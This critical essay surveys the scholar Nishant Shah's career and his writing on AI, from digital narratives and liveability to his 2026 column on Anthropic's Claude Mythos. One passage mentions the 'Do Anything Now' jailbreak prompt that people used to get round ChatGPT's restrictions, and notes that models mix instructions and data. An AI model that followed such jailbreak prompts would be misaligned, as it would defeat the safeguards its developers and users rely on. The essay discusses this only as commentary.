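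The essay's other main idea comes from the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". Programmers use it to attribute bad results to bad data, and Shah noticed that it also lets them treat a program as correct as long as it runs. He applied this to the doctored videos that circulated in India in 2016, when police arrested the student leader Kanhaiya Kumar for sedition. The videos were crude, but they only had to convince people for a short while. The saying fits the Dutch risk model better than the videos, because the videos' makers meant to deceive, whereas the model could run as its designers intended and still lead to the wrong people being accused.

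## What does he do in Hong Kong, and what does he argue about AI?

Shah is an associate professor in the School of Journalism and Communication at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and he has directed its Digital Narratives Studio since 2023. Those are the university's titles for him, but some biographies use a higher one. His profile at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research centre on the internet and society, lists him as "Professor of Global Media & Culture", and his biography at the Digital Narratives Studio lists him as "Professor and Director of Global Media and Communication". An author's note from 2024 uses "Professor (Assoc.)", so the higher titles probably just leave out "associate".

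He has also been a faculty associate, an affiliation for scholars who work elsewhere, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center since 2020. His department gives the dates as both "2020 – Present" and "2020-21", but Harvard still called him a faculty associate in January 2026, when it linked to his column *In the new year, let us imagine new ways to approach AI* (2026).

### The Digital Narratives Studio

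The Digital Narratives Studio does research and trains activists, mainly from the Majority World, the countries outside the rich West where most people live. On its website, the studio distinguishes stories, which everyone has, from narratives, which are selective and shaped by power. It opposes a "politics of despair", the habit of describing one crisis after another until people give up.

Digital Narratives Studio's *Reimagining Technologies* lists the projects on AI. In 2023 Shah, Fangyu Qing and Longhan Wei wrote a "scouting report" on human-centred AI with a music-therapy research group at ArtEZ, his former employer. A network called :GAIN prepares people in the global South for new forms of misinformation. The most ambitious project is Possible AIs, a week-long course that the studio runs with CREA, a feminist rights organisation that Shah has advised since 2018. The first was in Hong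 Kong in autumn 2025, and the second is due in Bangkok in January 2027.

Digital Narratives Studio's course *Possible AIs* (2025) offered 30 places to people from feminist and human rights groups and required no technical background. Participants would make a fragment of a prototype each day and combine the fragments on the last day into a concept for a different kind of AI. They would leave with concepts and contacts, not working software. People from organisations in the global South paid $2,000 and those from funders and international charities $4,000, plus a registration fee and travel. The price included a shared room, but it was high for a course about people whom AI's designers leave out, and there were very few scholarships.

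Shah has also worked on elections. In *The Making of Misinformed Choice*, Shah and Majumdar (2024) reviewed disinformation and the responses to it in nine Asian countries for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They found that digital disinformation was widespread, and argued that voters choose badly because they have too much information rather than too little. If they are right, fact-checking can only help so much, because every correction gives voters more information to deal with. Shah made a similar point about information overload in his 2022 book on the Indian internet.

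### A manifesto for India

Shah was writing about AI in newspapers almost five years before ChatGPT. In February 2018 the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, opened an AI research institute in Mumbai and said that "our intention" would determine what AI did. In "AI Manifesto", a column for The Indian Express (2018), Shah admitted he was surprised to agree. He thought too many people treated AI as purely technical, although image-recognition software had already labelled non-white faces as animals and helped authoritarian governments pick protesters out of crowds.

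He then asked why the government had not acted on the speech. He wrote that Japan, China and Singapore had started official discussions of AI ethics, while India had "a vacuum", even around Aadhaar. He wanted public money and thought to go into a manifesto for living with AI. The request was reasonable, and a government think tank published a national AI strategy with a section on ethics that June. But intention is a poor guide to his own examples, because nobody meant the software to insult people, and the surveillance of protesters worked as its buyers intended.

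### An old worry in a new system

Shah's main argument about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images from patterns in their training data) is historical. *The unbearable oldness of generative artificial intelligence* (Shah, 2024) begins with the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and many well-known technologists called for a pause. Shah objected that such calls make AI seem unprecedented and unknowable. The letter was narrower than he suggested, since it asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training only those systems more powerful than GPT-4. History alone also cannot show whether a pause is wise, because an old danger can grow.

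His history is about the digital narrative, an account that people make by storing, sorting and reordering data with computers. In 1979 the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard argued that computers would favour knowledge that machines can process and companies can sell over the stories through which societies had passed on what they knew. Twenty years later the media theorist Lev Manovich wrote that the database had replaced the narrative as the typical form of the age. A database is a list with no order of its own, and a video game can draw many different stories from a single database. Shah also discusses Vannevar Bush, who imagined a machine for saving trails between documents, and Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext".

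Shah reads all four as anxious that computers would let people manipulate a narrative without leaving a visible trace. That reading fits Lyotard and Manovich fairly well. But Bush and Nelson were enthusiasts proposing inventions, and a warning is harder to find in their work.

The article is most useful for its definitions of "fact" and "fidelity." Shah uses "fact" to mean that a reader can check where a narrative came from, and "fidelity" to mean that its parts are still in the order its author approved. Neither requires the narrative to be true. A forged letter has both if an archive has kept it intact and can trace it to the forger. An answer from ChatGPT usually has neither, because ChatGPT composes it afresh from patterns in a vast number of texts. This explains why a chatbot's false answer is harder to deal with than an ordinary lie, which comes from a particular person and has an original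 version. Shah does not always want fidelity, however. In *Really Fake*, he had defended a grandmother's freedom to retell her past differently each time.

### Turing, von Neumann and a wrong date

The second half of the article compares two designs for a computer that keeps its program in memory. In Shah's account, John von Neumann protected the original instructions so that people could always check later operations against them. Alan Turing treated instructions as numbers like any others, so a machine could alter its own instructions, run them in a different order, and reuse a routine without anyone having to think it through again. Shah saw ChatGPT as the fulfilment of Turing's design, a machine that becomes whatever the user prompts it to be.

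Shah dated the Turing quotations to 1935 and placed both Turing's and von Neumann's designs in the 1930s, but Turing wrote his proposal for the Automatic Computing Engine in late 1945, at the National Physical Laboratory near London. (Shah's reference list puts the laboratory in New Delhi, where India has one of the same name.) One of the quotations mentions delay lines, a form of memory that engineers adapted from wartime radar. The quoted ideas are still Turing's, but the wrong dates undermine the picture of two separate visions from the 1930s, because von Neumann's report came out first, in June 1945, and Turing told his readers to study it alongside his own proposal.

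The contrast is also overstated. Von Neumann let a program change part of an instruction, the address of the data it used. ChatGPT does not rewrite itself when somebody types a prompt, because the numbers that make up the model stay the same.

Turing's idea does fit language models in one respect. They receive both instructions and data as text and cannot reliably keep the two apart. Shah's example was "Do Anything Now", a prompt people used to get around ChatGPT's restrictions. He said the system had already computed and stored the harmful answers and was hiding them. ChatGPT actually composes each answer when asked, but he was right that the restrictions left the underlying ability in place.

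Shah concluded from all this that probability has displaced causality. Each word in ChatGPT's text follows the last because it is likely to, whereas events in an ordinary narrative follow one another because of what happened or because an author decided they should. Readers then assume that a fluent answer has been verified.

He overstated this when he wrote that there is "no possibility" of ChatGPT expressing a lack of knowledge. Even in 2023 it regularly told users that it knew nothing of events after its training data ended. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued that models guess because developers' tests reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know". OpenAI published figures for two of its smaller models on a set of short factual questions. The older one declined to answer 1 per cent of them and got 75 per cent wrong, while the newer one declined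 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong. Shah had noticed a real tendency, but it doesn't follow from the history of computing, and its strength depends on how developers train and test their models.

### Liveability

In *Doing things otherwise*, Shah (2025) turned from AI's effects on narratives to the people AI harms. The paper is about technology-facilitated gender- and sexuality-based violence, meaning abuse that targets people for their gender or sexuality and that digital tools enable or worsen. It draws on his work for the Feminist Internet Research Network, an Association for Progressive Communications project that he has advised since it began in 2018. He declared that the network paid him an honorarium. His department lists the role as ending in 2022, but about two years later he hosted a meeting in Chiang Mai, Thailand, for the network's third group of researchers.

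At that meeting, the group was discussing how to produce more interdisciplinary research on AI when a Latin American organiser, a former sex worker who campaigned for sex workers' rights, lost patience. "My body is not disciplined," she said, and told them to stop studying her. She complained that researchers in her region had spoken up for many voices but had still treated sex workers as people who know nothing and cannot be known.

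Shah took her outburst as a criticism of the usual remedy for AI's harms, which is to involve more disciplines. He argued that such projects often ask the people affected to "inform" a decision without giving them any power over it. He proposed starting instead from liveability, the conditions that let people thrive despite structural violence and technological harm. He credited the idea to the poet Audre Lorde. He does not cite the philosopher Judith Butler, who has written at length about what makes a life livable and whom many readers would think of first.

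He drew three lessons from the network, the first about data. When researchers find that a dataset leaves out women or queer people, they usually ask for more data, and so accept that everyone's life should become data. One of the network's partners worked with queer people who could not safely come out or leave home. They made "maps of aspiration", partly digital and partly physical routes to small places of company and safety, which nobody could verify or plot on an ordinary map. Another partner, a domestic violence helpline, trained a small language model on a narrowly chosen set of materials to give women in crisis a first response.

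His second lesson was that when development agencies give unconnected people access to AI, AI systems can also reach, identify and track those people. Shah described people in parts of sub-Saharan Africa who go to cybercafés in small groups and run their accounts from a shared terminal, so friends are present when someone makes a risky decision online. Queer members of the network wanted facial recognition to be opt-in, because others could use it to out them.

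The third lesson was that infrastructure includes people and land. In India, researchers found women who owned phones but could not read, and the keyboards and menus were in English. The women relied on their school-age children to operate the phones, though an engineer's diagram would leave the children out. Another partner worked with queer communities that were losing their land, and for them a safe place to live came before software.

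These cases are more persuasive than the theory around them. They show researchers noticing things that a survey of devices or datasets would miss. But Shah left out the projects' results because he believed he should not speak for his partners, so readers cannot tell whether the helpline's chatbot gave safe advice. That is a serious omission when the user is in danger. He also called liveability a starting point early in the paper and later a by-product of working together, which leaves a research team unsure whether to begin with it or hope it emerges. Finally, he used a woman's demand that academics leave her alone as material for an academic paper. He did not name her and he took her side, but he did not discuss the irony.

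### What the system does not show

Shah's next article, published in February 2026, argues that generative AI has turned authorship into a matter of concealment, according to the summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *What is a digital author?* The title echoes "What Is an Author?", in which Michel Foucault treated the author less as a person than as a function, a set of rules by which a society groups, trusts and polices texts.

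The question came out of a project at the studio. *An Anxious Encounter* (Zhou, 2023) introduced the project with a story about Zhou's little brother. She had told him that his toys would leave if he misbehaved. He asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether toys were alive, and Siri said no. Zhou felt that a machine had taken over her story. The plan was to collect public anxieties about generative AI in Hong Kong, India and Germany and ask what they had in common.

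Shah answers that for generative AI, "a missing data set is not a deterrent to the production of meaning", because the system predicts what the missing data might be from patterns elsewhere. When a library catalogue has no entry for a subject, the reader can see the gap, but a chatbot may fill it with something plausible, and the reader never learns that anything was missing. This is a more careful version of his 2024 claim about ignorance, since it concerns what readers can see and doesn't depend on the system always guessing.

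He had tried out the argument in a conference paper, *What my GenAI is not telling me* (Shah, 2024), which contrasted concealment with the age of the search engine. Shah argued that search had made revealing things, from whistleblowing to outing people, the main business of an online author, and had made every kind of withholding look like a political emergency. He wanted to recover a more favourable view of concealment from queer life and other practices in India, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Lucknow arrests he had written about in 2008, in which police used men's dating profiles against them, show why somebody might take that view. But a man who hides his sexuality from the police knows what he is hiding and why, whereas a chatbot that covers a gap protects nobody and does so without its user's agreement.

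### Columns for the general reader

In his newspaper columns, Shah is more hopeful and more direct. In *Protecting the individual from the AI* (The New Indian Express, 2024), he wrote that AI's opacity was no reason to give up on aligning it with human values. He argued that telling people AI is too big for them to influence only spreads "doom, gloom, and despair" and leaves the future to the few who control the systems. He also warned of "sapient technologies", though in his journal article, published the same month, he insisted that ChatGPT was in no way sapient. He may have been writing loosely for a wider public.

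He took that hope further in a January 2026 column, arguing that the AI companies now offer is one of several possible versions, and that profit-seeking oligarchies shaped it. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *In the new year, let us imagine new ways to approach AI*, he thought that people had to imagine alternatives together before they could hold governments, companies and universities responsible for making them possible. The helpline's small model is the best example he has given of such an alternative, but he has not explained who would pay for anything larger.

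### Claude Mythos

Four months later he was much gloomier. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company considered it too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic gave selected technology and financial companies access through Project Glasswing.

Shah responded on 1 May in The Indian Express' *Now, only damage control is possible* (2026). The online version, The Indian Express' *iMessage from Claude Mythos* (2026), opens with the digital commons, the shared infrastructure of open protocols and volunteer-maintained code on which private companies built the internet economy. He wrote that it had depended on the people who built it, the publics who used and contested it, and the governments that were supposed to regulate it. Large language models, he argued, had destabilised all three. Companies trained the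 models on public data and labour but decided in private how to govern them. He said regulation had become the last form of redress when it should have been the first defence, in a passage that Berkman Klein Center's *Message from Claude Mythos* quotes.

He mainly argued that technologies can be dangerous "in their very existence". He called Mythos "the nuclear version of generative AI" because it changed the conditions of security and trust whether or not anyone attacked with it. Events in India gave this some support. ThePrint reported that the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the threat "unprecedented", that banks received orders to secure their systems, and that officials were talking to Anthropic about access. The nuclear comparison is weaker on defence, because a bank can fix its own software using the same search for flaws that an attacker would use.

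Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) named Razorpay, Pine Labs and the owner of Paytm among the firms that wanted to use the model to test their systems. An opinion piece in ThePrint urged the government to begin with "a phone call" instead of a committee. A writer for IMPRI, a policy institute in Delhi, objected that seeking fair access might suit a small island state, but a large power with India's supply of engineers should aim higher.

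Security analysts mostly worried about old software and slow repairs. OECD's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Raises Cybersecurity Risks for Indian Enterprises* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, reports experts' fear that the model could find flaws faster than Indian banks and telecoms companies could patch them. In *The Making of a Mythos*, a brief for an Indian defence institute, Pradhan (2026) described the danger as existing weaknesses being turned into weapons. Her example was a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, that human reviewers had missed since about 1998. On this view, India can do a good deal, starting with faster patching, so Shah's headline about damage control sounds too resigned.

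Shah also predicted that other companies would build similar models without even Anthropic's "limited restraint". According to Open's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, OpenAI's Sam Altman once advocated strict government oversight but later opposed measures such as approval before launch, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for more regulation. This disagreement makes Shah's prediction plausible, though a company can oppose a legal requirement and still hold back a dangerous model.

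On 12 June, the American government made Anthropic cut off its strongest models for all foreign nationals. Chowdhury (2026) noted in *Mythos Blocked* that India had only just gained access. Shah had written that governments were losing their power to regulate. The American government plainly had plenty of that power while India's had very little, so his complaint applies much better to India than to governments in general.

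The May column is hard to reconcile with Shah's 2024 writing. He had criticised the pause letter for making AI seem unprecedented, yet the column's online headline included the claim that AI "needs slowing down". Editors usually write headlines, so the phrase may not be his. The column also uses the commons as a historical frame, and he never said in 2024 that AI was safe. He could fairly reply that he had objected to mystification, and that Mythos was a specific product with a known ability. But "once a capacity exists, it becomes normalised" is close to the fatalism he had warned newspaper readers against.

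The larger conflict is over what these systems can do. In 2024 Shah described ChatGPT as merely re-sequencing what people had already said. But nobody had described the OpenBSD flaw before Mythos found it, and Pradhan notes that finding it took a very specific chain of reasoning. If re-sequencing can find such a flaw, describing the technology that way no longer makes it sound less dangerous. In raising the alarm in 2026, Shah assumes a far more capable technology than he allowed for in his 2024 article, and he has yet to revise the earlier account.
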